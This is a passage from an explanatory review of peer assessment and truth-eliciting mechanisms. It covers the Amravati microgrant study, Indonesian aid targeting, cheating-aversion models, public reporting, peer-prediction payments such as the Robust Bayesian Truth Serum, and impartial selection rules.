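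Cross-reporting did not help to find the best judges. The owners also named the member with the most accurate information on each subject. In the 2017 version, the people they chose were 50 per cent more accurate than the rest, but in the published appendix, people whom at least three members had named showed no advantage. Tailors, vegetable sellers and grocers were not detectably better at ranking others in their own trade either.

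### Community reports about aid and credit elsewhere

Studies of aid in Indonesia found much less distortion. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, worked with the government in 400 villages as it expanded a programme that paid poor families 67 to 250 dollars a year. In half of the villages, officials chose recipients with a formula based on assets and family circumstances. In the other half, a village meeting ranked households by poverty, and its decision was final. The researchers randomly chose whether to invite everyone or only a handful of local leaders to each meeting.

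In the villages that held meetings, the households of formal leaders and their relatives were about 4 percentage points less likely to receive the money than other households with the same level of consumption. Their chances were no better when leaders met without the other villagers, although favouritism should have helped them most then. This suggests that leaders did not bend the rankings in favour of their families.

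Formal leaders and their relatives did get more than their share of three older programmes. They were 3 percentage points more likely than equally poor households to receive subsidised rice, 5 points more likely to receive an earlier cash payment and 8 points more likely to have free health insurance. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) found that this advantage arose when officials handed out the benefits, after communities and officials had drawn up the lists. It reduced welfare only slightly, because leaders' families were few and only 9 per cent richer than others. Averaged over the four programmes, removing the advantage would have increased the possible gain in welfare by about half a percentage point, whereas collecting better data on poverty could have increased it by more than 20 times as much.

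The Indonesian and Amravati results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Alatas and colleagues looked for an advantage to leaders' families. As Hussam and colleagues point out, that comparison would miss villagers who favoured an ordinary cousin or friend. The Indonesian study also had no group that ranked households for research only, so it cannot show how much more accurate the rankings would have been without money at stake.

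The lies that would help a friend or relative also differed. In Amravati, an owner had to overstate a friend's income or assets, and only about four neighbours gave a ranking. In Indonesia, a villager had to make a household look poorer than it was, often in front of much of the village. Alatas and colleagues suggest that it is hard to pretend to be among the poorest tenth. This might explain why leaders' families gained from the rice programme, which reached 75 per cent of households, but not from a programme that reached only 12 per cent.

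Hussam and colleagues also review evidence on who makes good choices when the choices matter. In Malawi, village chiefs were more likely than a formula to give fertiliser subsidies to households that said they would benefit from them. Skilled workers in Kolkata could recommend other skilled workers when they had an incentive. In South Africa, borrowers who recommended a friend for a loan did no better than the lender at finding people who would repay. The lender could consult a credit bureau and accepted only people who met its criteria, so the borrowers may have had little information to add.

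## Reputation and public reporting as checks on lying

If contestants cared only about the prize, they would all report 10-0-0-0-0 and their scores would be useless. Real contestants lie much less, perhaps partly because they don't want the others to think they cheated. An organiser can try to strengthen that motive by letting group members see one another's reports. In Amravati, this made reports more accurate when there were no stakes, but it made little difference when a grant was at stake.

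### How suspicion can restrain a winner

When people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number, some tell the truth, some claim the best-paid number and others exaggerate a little. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2018), in *Lies in disguise*, explain this mixture with "perceived cheating aversion". In their theory, people lose utility in proportion to how much others think they cheated, but not from lying itself.

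Dufwenberg and colleagues extend the idea to contests in which everyone knows how good each entry is but sees only who won. A loser's utility is 0, and the winner's is

1 − θ × *c*

where 1 is the value of the prize, *c* is the amount of cheating that others expect of the winner, and θ is how much the winner minds their suspicion. A contestant's cheating is the number of points they add to their own score plus the average number they take from each rival. In the earlier example, Bo deserved 7 and his rivals deserved 8, 6, 5 and 3. If he reports 10-0-0-0-0, he cheats by 3 + 22/4 = 8.5 points. If he gives himself 10, Anna 5 and the others honest scores, he cheats by only 3.75 points, and still beats her.

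If θ is zero and scores have an upper limit, everyone tells the biggest lie possible. For any θ above zero, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own) where every contestant sometimes cheats and sometimes wins, but better contestants win more often.

In the equilibrium that the researchers construct, each contestant sometimes reports honestly and sometimes raises their own score just enough to reach a total of *T*, which is the same for everyone. A contestant who preferred winning to losing would claim a little more and be sure to win, and one who preferred losing would claim less. For both choices to remain attractive, suspicion must exactly cancel the value of the prize:

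θ × *p* × (*T* − *Nx*) = 1

Here *N* is the number of contestants, *x* is the score a contestant deserves, and *p* is how often that contestant cheats. A strong contestant needs few extra points to reach *T*, so they can cheat more often before the others' suspicion outweighs the prize.

The table applies this to the five contestants from the earlier example, with θ at 0.4, *T* at 45 and no upper limit on scores. On average, others expect each of them to cheat by 2.5 points, because 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.

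| Contestant | Deserved score | Points added when cheating | Chance of cheating | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 5 | 1 in 2 | 62% |
| Bo | 7 | 10 | 1 in 4 | 16% |
| Carla | 6 | 15 | 1 in 6 | 10% |
| David | 5 | 20 | 1 in 8 | 7% |
| Ellen | 3 | 30 | 1 in 12 | 5% |

Anna wins most often partly because she cheats most often, though by the smallest amount. She also wins whenever nobody cheats, which happens a quarter of the time.

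The construction makes the odd assumption that people judge a winner by how much cheating they expected from that person before they saw the result. Honest reports would leave Ellen with 15 points, so if she wins, everyone should realise that she added 30. If they did, the harm to her from their suspicion would be 12 times the value of the prize, and she would rather lose. It is still plausible that suspicion deters weak contestants most, but the exact chances of winning mean little.

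In real contests people disagree about quality, so a surprising win may have an innocent explanation. Dufwenberg and colleagues add a probability, ε, that the winner did not knowingly cheat. The more likely others think this is, the more a contestant can cheat before suspicion cancels out the prize. With θ at 2, the revised formula implies 0.25 points of expected cheating when ε is 20 per cent and 1 point when it is 50 per cent. The size of the effect is less believable than its direction, because the formula doesn't reduce to the original when ε is zero, although Dufwenberg and colleagues say it does, and it gives an equilibrium of this kind only if θ is above 1.

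More cheating does not necessarily make the contest worse at finding the best entry. Contestants' chances of winning move closer together if they aim for the same total but cheat more often, but may hardly change if they cheat by larger amounts instead. The researchers leave it to experiments to determine which happens.

### The Gothenburg experiment

Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the model on 140 people in 28 groups of five. Each person had three minutes to list unusual uses for a piece of paper, such as making a hat or insulating a house. They learned only afterwards that the group would score all five lists for originality, so the prospect of unfair marks could not have discouraged them from working, as it may have discouraged the students stuffing envelopes. The winner received 500 kronor (about 50 dollars) and the others received 50 kronor each.

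To decide who deserved to win, the researchers compared the lists with answers that more than 100 people had given to the same task in an earlier study. A list ranked higher if it had more valid answers, covered more categories and contained ideas that few of those people had thought of. When 278 students later judged a sample of the lists, their assessments agreed closely with this ranking.

Only eight people, or 5.7 per cent, reported 10-0-0-0-0. On average, participants gave themselves 7.14 points and each of the others 4.32. These averages would have been about equal if everyone had judged the lists honestly and without bias, because each list received one score from its creator and four from rivals.

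The scores still contained useful information. A random draw would have given each list a 20 per cent chance of winning, but the best list in a group won 38 per cent of the time, the second-best 30 per cent, the third 19 per cent and the fourth 11 per cent. The worst never won. The model predicts that even the worst contestant wins occasionally, but the lack of a win in 28 contests is weak evidence against this, because a list with a 5 per cent chance, like Ellen's, would lose all 28 about a quarter of the time.

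Besides lying, honest disagreement about originality helps explain why the best list usually lost. The scores affected the prize in every group, so the experiment can't show how often the best list would have won if participants had no reason to lie.

It is also unclear whether concern for reputation discouraged lying. Participants did not know who else was in their group, and the researchers identified the winner only by an ID number, so nobody could connect a suspicious win with a particular person. Some winners may still have disliked the thought of being suspected, but a private dislike of lying would explain the results just as well.

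Overconfidence could explain part of the gap between 7.14 and 4.32. People also know what they meant by each answer on their own list, while their rivals see only a few handwritten words.

*Gender differences in performance evaluations* (Görlitz and Sels, 2025) provides some evidence that not all high self-scores are sincere. In a very similar tournament, men rated themselves higher than women did, but the difference disappeared when the researchers announced that everyone would see an objective measure of all five performances at the end. Participants had not yet seen the measure when they gave their scores, so it could not have corrected their opinions of their own work. More likely, the announcement changed what they were willing to claim, although it may also have made some of them think harder. The two studies share an author and a design, so they may not be fully independent.

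Dufwenberg and colleagues made the same kind of announcement to half of their participants, expecting that less ambiguity would mean less cheating. Two people in those sessions told the maximal lie, compared with six in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the paper's estimates, the best list won in 6 of 14 groups with the announcement and 5 of 14 without it. One extra win is almost no evidence about whether the announcement worked, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiment was too small to detect such an effect. They do not report whether the gap between self-scores and other scores narrowed, which would be a more direct test because the model predicts less cheating but not necessarily better winners.

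### Public rankings in Amravati

Contestants in Gothenburg never saw one another's scores. In Amravati, Hussam and colleagues had half of their groups reveal every ranking. Owners first answered behind screens, then sat in a circle with their clipboards. The surveyors said this was so that a coordinator could record the answers, but the real purpose was to let owners see one another's rankings, and they almost always looked. Owners knew beforehand, from a video and several practice rounds, that their neighbours would see how they had ranked them. In the private groups, nobody ever saw anyone else's answers.

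The table measures accuracy as before, by how many percentiles higher an owner actually was for every ten percentiles higher the other members ranked them.

| Groups | Private rankings | Public rankings |
|---|---|---|
| No stake, no payment for truthfulness | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Grant at stake, no payment | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| No stake, payment | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Grant at stake, payment | 2.6 | 1.6 |

In groups that were not paid for truthfulness, public reporting more than doubled the accuracy of rankings when nothing was at stake, but barely changed it when a grant was at stake. When the researchers did pay for truthfulness, rankings were less accurate in public than in private. Hussam and colleagues suggest that publicity and payment may be substitutes, or that payments work less well when neighbours are watching. Either way, these results give an organiser who already pays for truthful reports no reason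 to make them public.

The contrast between the two unpaid rows is less certain than it looks. With a grant at stake, the 95 per cent confidence interval for publicity's effect runs from a loss of 1.2 percentiles to a gain of 1.6, so publicity might have more than doubled accuracy there too. If publicity worked equally well with and without a stake, chance alone would produce a contrast this large about 9 per cent of the time.

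The figure of 3.4 also accounts for much of the apparent harm from the stake. In the public, unpaid groups, accuracy fell from 3.4 without a stake to 1.4 with one, about 70 per cent of the total fall across the four rows. In the private, unpaid groups, it fell only from 1.5 to 1.2. If people in the public, unpaid groups without a stake happened to know their neighbours unusually well, the experiment overstates both the benefit of publicity and the harm from the stake.

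Publicity had no detectable effect on how accurately people ranked themselves. The published appendix also reports no average effect in estimates labeled as covering rankings of others, but the label is probably wrong because the estimates and the number of observations match those for self-rankings.

In the 2017 version of their study, Hussam and colleagues listed public reporting among the techniques that substantially improve accuracy. In the later version, they dropped it and wrote that the result with stakes may cast doubt on its usefulness in practice. J-PAL reports the weak result with stakes in its summary but still concludes that public reporting can offset strategic misreporting.

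### Fear of exposure and pressure from relatives

Hussam and colleagues expected publicity to encourage both honesty and favouritism. Neighbours who notice a dishonest ranking may think less of the person who gave it, but relatives, friends and influential neighbours will also notice who failed to support them. A grant strengthens both pressures, so they could cancel out.

People's rankings of their relatives give some support to the idea that reporting in public restrains favouritism. In unpaid groups with nothing at stake, the advantage people gave a relative fell from 0.47 places in private to 0.02 in public. The advantage they gave a close friend fell much less, from 0.34 to 0.25 places.

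There is less evidence that family pressure cancelled this benefit when a grant was at stake. If it had, relatives should have done better under public reporting than fear of exposure alone would allow. Their advantage fell from 0.32 to 0.21 places. This drop was smaller than the one without a stake, but the difference could be due to chance. The true effect of publicity could have ranged from removing the whole advantage to nearly doubling it. The 2017 version also describes its analysis of family rankings as exploratory because the researchers had not preregistered it.

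Publicity may have improved the reports without making anyone more honest. People had little reason to lie when nothing was at stake, but they may have taken more care over answers that their neighbours would see. They also saw everyone's answers before the next question, so they could learn from one another. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from a greater willingness to tell the truth.

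Exposure can restrain liars only if other people recognise the lie. When the owners predicted who would gain most from a grant, all members of a group agreed about a person in fewer than 15 per cent of cases. Someone who ranked a cousin too high could therefore claim an honest difference of opinion. If Bo's score sheet were public, people would easily recognise 10-0-0-0-0 as cheating, but they might not notice if he cheated by giving himself 10 and Anna 5.

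For the same reason, public reporting should deter lying more when peers report counts, which others can check, than when they give opinions about quality. No experiment described here has compared the two under public reporting.

### Retaliation and anonymity

Public reports expose honest critics as well as liars. If Anna gives Bo a low mark he deserves, he may mark her down next time or refuse her a favour, even if he knows the mark was fair.

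The owners in Amravati had a lot to lose from a quarrel. On average, they reported visiting another group member 22 times in the previous month, and more than half regularly discussed private family or business matters with someone in the group. An owner ranked low in one round could also retaliate in the next, a few minutes later. Comparing successive rounds would give better evidence of retaliation than comparing the average accuracy of public and private groups.

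Fear of retaliation can distort assessments differently depending on the format. On a 0-to-10 scale, a nervous reporter can give everyone a 9. In a ranking, somebody has to come last, and the safest choice is the person least able to retaliate. Public reporting could therefore reduce favouritism towards relatives while increasing it towards a landlord, an employer or a senior colleague.

Public reporting is most promising where members can check one another's claims and would think worse of a liar than of someone who let down a friend. It is a poor choice where members depend on those they assess, or where a low mark could start a feud. Concern for reputation deters lying less when the prize is larger, because there is more to gain from lying. A larger prize may also make the losers angrier with whoever marked them down.

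Anonymity protects reporters from retaliation, but it also protects liars. On Threadless, designers could not retaliate against an honest critic or against a competitor who had lowered a rival's score to win.

A compromise is to have people sign their reports but show them only to the organiser. Contestants then can't easily retaliate, and the organiser can look for reporters who repeatedly mark down close rivals. Dufwenberg and colleagues note that journal editors already review referees' reports, and that managers supplement colleagues' assessments with performance data. Such checks need outside evidence or a long record of each person's reports. In Amravati, a surveyor sat beside every owner, even in the private groups, but would have struggled to tell on the spot whether someone was lying about a neighbour's income.

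## Paying reporters to tell the truth

Concern for reputation deters lying less as the prize grows, so an organiser with a valuable prize may want to pay for honesty instead. Truthfulness payments follow a rule meant to make honest reports earn reporters the most money. In Amravati, such payments roughly doubled the accuracy of private reports about neighbours when a grant was at stake. The payments were small, but so was the amount a reporter could gain by lying. If one report could decide a large prize, the payments might have to exceed the prize.

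### Payment against a later outcome

Payment is simplest when the organiser can check the report later. Suppose Bo states the probability, *y*, that Anna's business will make a profit next year, and the organiser pays him once the year is over. Paying him in proportion to the probability he gave to whatever happened would encourage him to exaggerate. If he believes the probability of a profit is 0.8, his average payment is proportional to 0.8*y* + 0.2(1 − *y*), which is highest when he claims to be certain of a profit.

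A proper scoring rule avoids this problem by giving forecasters their highest average score when they state what they believe. One example is the quadratic scoring rule. In the version that Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, use, the score is

2*y* − *y*² if the event happens, and 1 − *y*² if it does not.

If Bo reports his true belief, 0.8, he scores 0.96 if Anna makes a profit and 0.36 if she doesn't, or 0.84 on average. If he reports 0.5, he scores 0.75 either way. If he reports 0.2 to hurt her, he averages only 0.48. In general, a false report lowers the reporter's average score by the square of its distance from the true belief.

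Because of the squaring, reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers Bo's expected score by only 0.01 points, so he will shade his forecast a little if that helps him win. Suppose he is competing with Anna for 100 dollars, and his chance of winning rises steadily as he lowers his forecast, gaining 5 percentage points between 0.8 and 0.2. If he is paid 34 dollars per point of his score, he does best by reporting about 0.68. Doubling the payment halves the distortion, so he reports about 0.74, but no payment removes it completely.

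More generally, Wüthrich, York and Parkes prove in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* that when reporters care about a decision that depends on their forecasts, no finite budget can guarantee that they won't manipulate it. The possible distortion grows in proportion to the reporters' total stake divided by the budget. If the decision depends on the average forecast and the total stake is fixed, the distortion shrinks as the number of reporters grows. In a contest, however, each additional rival adds another stake, so adding rivals may not reduce the distortion.

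Outcomes can also be expensive to check, easy to manipulate or slow to arrive. Hussam and colleagues worried that people who distrust outsiders would want their money on the day they gave their reports. Some outcomes never arrive, such as what a research project would have found if its proposal had not lost.

### Payment against other people's reports

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score each report against other people's reports, so the organiser can pay everyone immediately without knowing the right answer.

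Paying judges for agreeing with each other isn't enough to make them truthful. Suppose nine in ten entries are good, and each judge forms the right impression 80 per cent of the time. A judge with a bad impression of an entry should still expect about 62 per cent of the others to have a good one. If the organiser paid for agreement, that judge would expect to earn more by calling the entry good.

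Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved this problem in 2005 with payments that allow for how common each answer is likely to be. As Witkowski and Parkes explain, that method works only if the judges start with the same expectations and the organiser knows what they are. Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, works without the organiser knowing those expectations. It asks judges for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than the judges predicted.

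Honest answers have an advantage under this rule because people's impressions influence their predictions. Suppose an entry is equally likely to be good or bad, and impressions are again right 80 per cent of the time. Someone with a good impression expects 68 per cent of the others to share it, while someone with a bad impression expects only 32 per cent to have a good one. The person with the good impression should therefore expect the average prediction to be about 56 per cent, and "good" to be more common than predicted.

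Prelec's rule needs a large group, however, and how large depends on expectations the organiser doesn't know. Witkowski and Parkes give an example with three people in which an honest report scores −0.45 on average and a lie scores 0.30. The need for a large group is a serious limitation because contestants who assess one another often work in groups of about five.

### The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum

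Witkowski and Parkes designed the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for groups as small as three. Suppose Bo, Carla and David each judge whether Anna's entry is good. Each of them gives two reports:

- an opinion, *x*, which is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad"
- a prediction, *y*, of the share of people who will report "good"

To pay Bo, the organiser starts with Carla's prediction and raises it by an amount δ if Bo reports "good", or lowers it by δ if he reports "bad". The organiser then uses the quadratic rule, *R*, to score both this adjusted prediction and Bo's own prediction against David's opinion:

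Bo's score = *R*(Carla's prediction ± δ, David's opinion) + *R*(Bo's prediction, David's opinion)

Bo's opinion affects only the first part, called the information score, and his prediction affects only the second. He has a reason to predict honestly because the quadratic rule is proper.

Bo has a reason to report honestly because his impression adds information to Carla's. If he has a good impression of Anna's entry, then whatever Carla's impression was, the two together make a "good" from David more likely than Carla thought. Raising her prediction therefore brings it closer to what Bo would expect if he knew her impression, and the quadratic rule rewards the closer prediction. If his impression is bad, he does better when her prediction is lowered.

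In Witkowski and Parkes's rule, δ is the smaller of Carla's prediction and 1 minus her prediction. If she predicts 0.68, δ is 0.32, and the adjusted prediction is either 1 or 0.36. Hussam and colleagues call δ "arbitrary" in their appendix. In theory, any positive δ makes honesty pay better, but the reward for honesty grows in proportion to δ. Witkowski and Parkes chose the largest δ that always keeps the adjusted prediction between 0 and 1, which also ensures that nobody owes the organiser money.

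The rule depends on several assumptions. Reporters must share beliefs before they form their own impressions, although the organiser need not know these beliefs. A good impression must make people expect more good impressions from others. Reporters must also want to earn as much as possible on average, regardless of risk. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that anyone who lies while everyone else is honest earns less on average.

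The proof also assumes that reporters care only about the payment, but people competing for a prize care about winning it too. Wüthrich and colleagues knew of no peer-prediction model that dealt with this conflict of interest. An organiser can try to overcome it by multiplying the payments until reporters lose more by lying than they gain.

### The payment needed to protect a 100-dollar prize

Suppose again that Anna's entry is equally likely to be good or bad, and that impressions are right 80 per cent of the time. Bo's impression is good. Carla and David report honestly, so Carla predicts 0.68 if her impression is good and 0.32 if it is bad. δ is 0.32 in both cases. The table gives Bo's average information score for an honest "good" and a dishonest "bad".

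| Carla's impression | Probability, as Bo sees it | Adjusted prediction if Bo is honest | Adjusted prediction if he lies | Chance that David reports "good" | Score for honesty | Score for lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 68% | 1.00 | 0.36 | 76% | 0.765 | 0.656 |
| Bad | 32% | 0.64 | 0.00 | 50% | 0.730 | 0.500 |
| Average | | | | 68% | 0.754 | 0.606 |

Lying lowers Bo's score by about 0.147 points. If it also raises his chance of winning a 100-dollar prize by 5 percentage points, he gains 5 dollars on average. Paying him 5/0.147, or about 34 dollars, per point would cancel that gain, and paying slightly more would make honesty strictly better.

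This is expensive because the organiser pays honest reporters for their whole score, not just the part they would lose by lying. At 34 dollars a point, Bo would earn an average of about 26 dollars from his information score and 27 from his prediction score. If five contestants each assessed four rivals and every lie brought the same gain, the organiser would expect to pay over 1,000 dollars to protect a 100-dollar prize. Paying less for predictions would save money without making it more attractive for Bo to lie about Anna, since that lie doesn't lower his prediction score. The information scores alone would still cost about 510 dollars.

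The necessary payment also depends on how reliable people's impressions are.

| Impressions that are right | Points lost by lying | Dollars per point needed to offset a 5-dollar gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.037 | 136 |
| 70% | 0.113 | 44 |
| 80% | 0.147 | 34 |
| 90% | 0.083 | 60 |

When impressions are barely better than guesses, one person's opinion does little to predict another's, so a reporter loses little by lying. This is a problem for contests in art or research, where even honest judges often disagree. The payment rises again at 90 per cent because Carla's prediction is then closer to 0 or 1, which makes δ smaller. The organiser would usually not know in advance how reliable people's impressions are, or how much someone could gain by lying.

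### What the payments did in Amravati

Hussam and colleagues paid half of their groups under a version of the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum. The rule handles only yes-or-no answers, so the researchers split each ranking of five people into 25 such answers, each on whether a particular owner held a particular rank. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extended the rule to questions with more than two possible answers.

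Surveyors collected predictions by giving each owner 20 coins for every neighbour. An owner who expected 8 out of 20 people in the community to place that neighbour in the top fifth for assets put 8 coins on that fifth and distributed the rest among the others. The surveyor worked out and paid the money in private after each question. Groups that were not paid for truthfulness received a fixed sum and did not make predictions.

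When a grant was at stake and reports were private, payments raised the accuracy of reports about others from 1.2 to 2.6 percentiles for every ten percentiles in the ranking. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this gain runs from slightly below zero to 3.0 percentiles, so the true improvement could be anywhere from nothing to very large. Averaged over private and public groups, accuracy rose from 1.3 to 2.2. It was 2.4 without a stake or payments, so the payments restored most of the accuracy lost when a grant was at stake. Both gains narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance.

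Payments did not make self-reports more accurate. When a grant was at stake and reporting was private, payments lowered the accuracy of self-reports from 1.6 to 0.9 percentiles, a drop that could be due to chance. Some owners may have sincerely overrated themselves, which paying for honesty does not correct. However, an organiser can ignore self-reports, so this matters less than it would if payments had failed for reports about rivals.

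The improvement in reports about others may not have come only from greater honesty. Payments also raised accuracy, from 1.5 to 2.8, in private groups with nothing at stake, where people had little reason to lie. Owners may have taken more care because they were earning money, or because the coins made them think about what other people knew. A comparison group that used the coins without being paid for truthfulness would have helped separate these explanations.

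Hussam and colleagues write that payments reduced favouritism towards relatives and close friends. The clearest evidence comes from private groups with no grant at stake, where payments cut the advantage people gave a close friend from 0.34 places to 0.08. When a grant was at stake, the advantage of relatives fell from 0.32 to 0.23 places, and friends had almost no advantage even without payments. These changes could easily be due to chance. The evidence that payments made reports more accurate is therefore stronger than the evidence that they stopped people from helping their families.

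### Whether small payments can protect large prizes

The researchers told owners that reporting their true beliefs would earn them about 100 rupees extra on average, or two-thirds of a day's wage. They designed the payments to average 25 rupees per question. Payments for the question about who would gain most from a grant totaled 17,000 rupees, which would cost a lender making 450 loans about 40 rupees per loan.

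The actual gain from lying was also small. A top ranking was worth about 48 rupees, and a single neighbour's lie would not always change who came top. The promised 100 rupees may therefore have exceeded the gain from lying. However, owners who overestimated the stake may have passed up what they thought was a larger gain.

If one report instead decided who received the whole 6,000-rupee grant, an owner who could turn an even chance of winning into a certainty by lying would gain 3,000 rupees on average, 30 times the promised extra payment. In the worked example, the same change in Bo's chances would gain him 50 dollars on average. The organiser would then have to pay about 340 dollars a point, and Bo would earn about 520 dollars on average for assessing one rival for a 100-dollar prize.

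These calculations assume that Bo has no scruples about lying. The students and the tomato packers lied less than they would have if they had cared only about money, and a modest payment might be enough to keep someone honest who already dislikes lying. Telling people they will be paid for honesty may also remind them that the organiser cares about it. The Amravati experiment cannot show how much either effect would help with a larger prize, because the researchers did not vary the size of the payment or the grant.

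Very large payments would also make risk aversion a bigger problem, because people who dislike risk may prefer a safer payment to one that is higher on average. Assuming that reporters don't mind risk is reasonable for 25 rupees, but less so for several hundred dollars.

### How peer prediction compares with payment on outcomes

*Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016) compared the two kinds of payment in an experiment with farmers in India. The farmers reported on their neighbours, knowing that the reports would help decide who received cash prizes. Some received no payment for accuracy, some were paid based on later outcomes, and some were paid based on other farmers' reports. Without payments, farmers lied in favour of family and friends. Both kinds of payment made the reports more accurate by similar amounts.

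This is encouraging for organisers who cannot wait for outcomes, but the two groups of paid farmers heard different explanations. Hussam and colleagues report that surveyors explained the outcome rule completely, but told people in the peer-prediction groups only that honesty would earn them the most. The comparison therefore supports peer prediction combined with that promise. It does not show how well peer prediction would work if people understood the rule and tried to exploit it.

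Roth and Rigol also tested whether that promise was true. They estimated what respondents believed about others' reports, and used those estimates to calculate how much each respondent could expect to earn from an honest or a dishonest report. Under the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents could expect to earn the most by reporting honestly. The test is useful because real neighbours may not hold the beliefs that the theory assumes. However, it covers only the truthfulness payment, and a large enough prize could still make lying worthwhile.

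### When everyone gives the same answer

Honesty is only one of the equilibria. If everyone calls every entry "good" and predicts that everyone else will do the same, each person receives the maximum score of 2, compared with about 1.54 for honest reports in the worked example. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) point out in *Trick or Treat* that participants who coordinate this way provide no useful information.

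Competitors gain even more from lying if they all call Anna's entry "bad" and predict that the others will too. They each still score 2, the maximum payment, and the low ratings help them beat her. They don't need to agree on this in advance, because each already has a reason to mark her down. If Bo expects Carla and David to call her entry "bad", the payment gives him no reason to call it "good".

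Witkowski and Parkes accept that peer prediction always has multiple equilibria unless the organiser can trust some of the reports. For groups of at least four, they suggest fixing the total budget, leaving out one person at random and giving that person whatever the others do not earn. Everyone's average payment is then the same in every equilibrium where all are treated alike, so the group cannot earn more by agreeing on a single answer. This removes the financial advantage of calling everything "good", but Anna's rivals would still improve their chances of winning the prize by calling her entry "bad".

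A more promising reply is to obtain some trusted reports. An organiser could have an independent expert judge a random sample of entries, and score contestants on how closely their assessments match the expert's, without telling them which entries are in the sample. This also costs money, but it gives contestants a reason to be honest even if they expect their rivals to lie.

Trusted reports would also help when people share a mistaken belief. Suppose most neighbours think a shop is profitable because it is always busy, but one has seen the accounts and knows it is losing money. If she still expects the others to call it profitable, peer prediction may pay her to agree with them. Payment based on actual outcomes would reward her knowledge. Peer prediction can at best collect people's honest opinions, including their prejudices.

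Witkowski and Parkes have a separate method for people who start with different beliefs. It requires each person to make a prediction before and after forming an impression. This can work for a product that someone is about to try, but not for neighbours who have known one another for years.

### Telling people that honesty pays without showing them the rule

The owners in Amravati never saw the payment formula. Many had little experience with numbers, and the researchers thought explaining it was not feasible. Hussam and colleagues compare this with the programme that matches new American doctors with hospitals. That programme advises doctors to rank hospitals by their true preferences without explaining why that is best.

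The comparison holds only if the advice is true. In a contest, "you will earn the highest payment by being honest" can be true even when "you cannot do better than to be honest" is false, because a reporter who lies may gain more from the prize than they lose in payments. People who noticed the difference might stop trusting the organiser.

Hussam and colleagues expect experience to confirm the advice, since honesty should earn more over time. But individual payments vary a lot. In the worked example, an honest Bo gets an information score of zero about 16 per cent of the time, when Carla has a good impression and David has a bad one. He would have scored 0.87 by lying. It could take him many rounds to learn that honesty pays better.

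Explaining the rule can also make reports worse. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students in Pittsburgh the probability that a randomly chosen urn was red, then asked them to report it, so the researchers could recognise a false report. The quadratic rule determined each student's chance of winning 8 dollars. If the true probability was 0.8, an honest report gave an 84 per cent chance of winning overall, and reporting 0.7 lowered this only to 83 per cent.

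Students who saw how each possible report would affect their chances made more false reports than those who did not, and their reports moved towards 50 per cent. In *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), an earlier version of the study, the error rate with full information was above 40 per cent. The students may have struggled to combine the two chances, or preferred a more even chance whichever urn it was. Students given a calculator to combine the chances made fewer false reports and no longer leaned towards 50 per cent, but errors remained common.

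Another group learned about the payments gradually, through feedback after each round. At first, they made false reports as rarely as students who knew nothing about the figures, but eventually they did so as often as students who had seen everything. This is evidence against the idea that experience makes people more honest, although it comes from a different payment rule.

The finding does not mean an organiser should always hide the rule. Roth and Rigol's farmers gave more accurate reports under an outcome rule that surveyors had fully explained. The students in Pittsburgh had no rival to harm, and a small shift towards the middle does less damage than giving the best contestant a zero. The students also reported probabilities, whereas the opinion in the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum is a yes or no.

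The same shift could still affect the predictions that this rule uses. If entries are equally likely to be good or bad, the shift does no harm, even if everyone predicts 50 per cent. But if nine in ten entries are good, a reporter with a bad impression still expects 62 per cent of the others to report "good". If Carla predicted only 50 per cent, that reporter would earn more by reporting "good" than by telling the truth.

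A recent test of Prelec's original truth serum was also discouraging. *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025) is a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect data. Neville and Williams asked 877 people whether they agreed with socially undesirable statements. One group received an ordinary incentive, a second received payments under the truth serum, and a third received those payments plus an interim payment meant to build trust. They expected the truth serum to make people admit to more undesirable views, but people in the truth-serum groups agreed with fewer of the statements. The interim payment made no significant difference. Neville and Williams note that this was the second registered report to challenge the method.

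The study did not test the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, and its participants were not competing for a prize. They may have been tempted to lie to look good, whereas Bo is tempted to lie so that Anna loses. The researchers could not check individual answers, so they had to assume that more admissions meant more honesty. Their result is most relevant to self-reports, which payments did not make more accurate in Amravati either.

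## Rules that stop a report from affecting the reporter's own chances

When a prize is valuable, paying contestants enough to make them report truthfully can cost more than the prize itself. Under an impartial rule, a contestant's report can't change their own chance of being selected, so lying can't help them win. The drawback is that the best candidate will sometimes lose. The rule also gives contestants no reason to be honest, so they may still lie to help a friend who is competing.

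### What impartiality requires

Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, define impartiality for contests in which people nominate one another. Let *r* stand for everybody's reports and *p*ᵢ(*r*) for contestant *i*'s chance of winning. A rule is impartial if

*p*ᵢ(*r*) = *p*ᵢ(*r*′) whenever *r* and *r*′ differ only in *i*'s own report.

A rule is impartial if no contestant's report can affect their own chance of winning, whatever the others report. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (Cembrano, Klimm and Merino, 2024) uses the same definition for numerical scores. A pure lottery is impartial, as is always giving the prize to one contestant chosen in advance, but both ignore the reports. An organiser therefore needs a rule that is impartial and also uses the reports well.

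Giving the prize to whoever has the most nominations is not impartial, even if nobody can nominate themselves. Suppose five contestants each nominate one other person. Bo, Carla and David nominate Anna, while Anna and Ellen nominate Bo. Anna wins three to two. If Bo nominates Carla instead, he and Anna tie on two, and his chance of winning rises from zero to a half.

### The partition rule

A partition rule separates the judges from the people they judge. In the version that Alon and colleagues proposed in 2011, the organiser tosses a coin for each contestant to decide whether they are a judge or a candidate. The candidate with the most nominations from judges wins, and the organiser breaks ties at random. If everyone becomes a judge, the organiser draws the winner at random.

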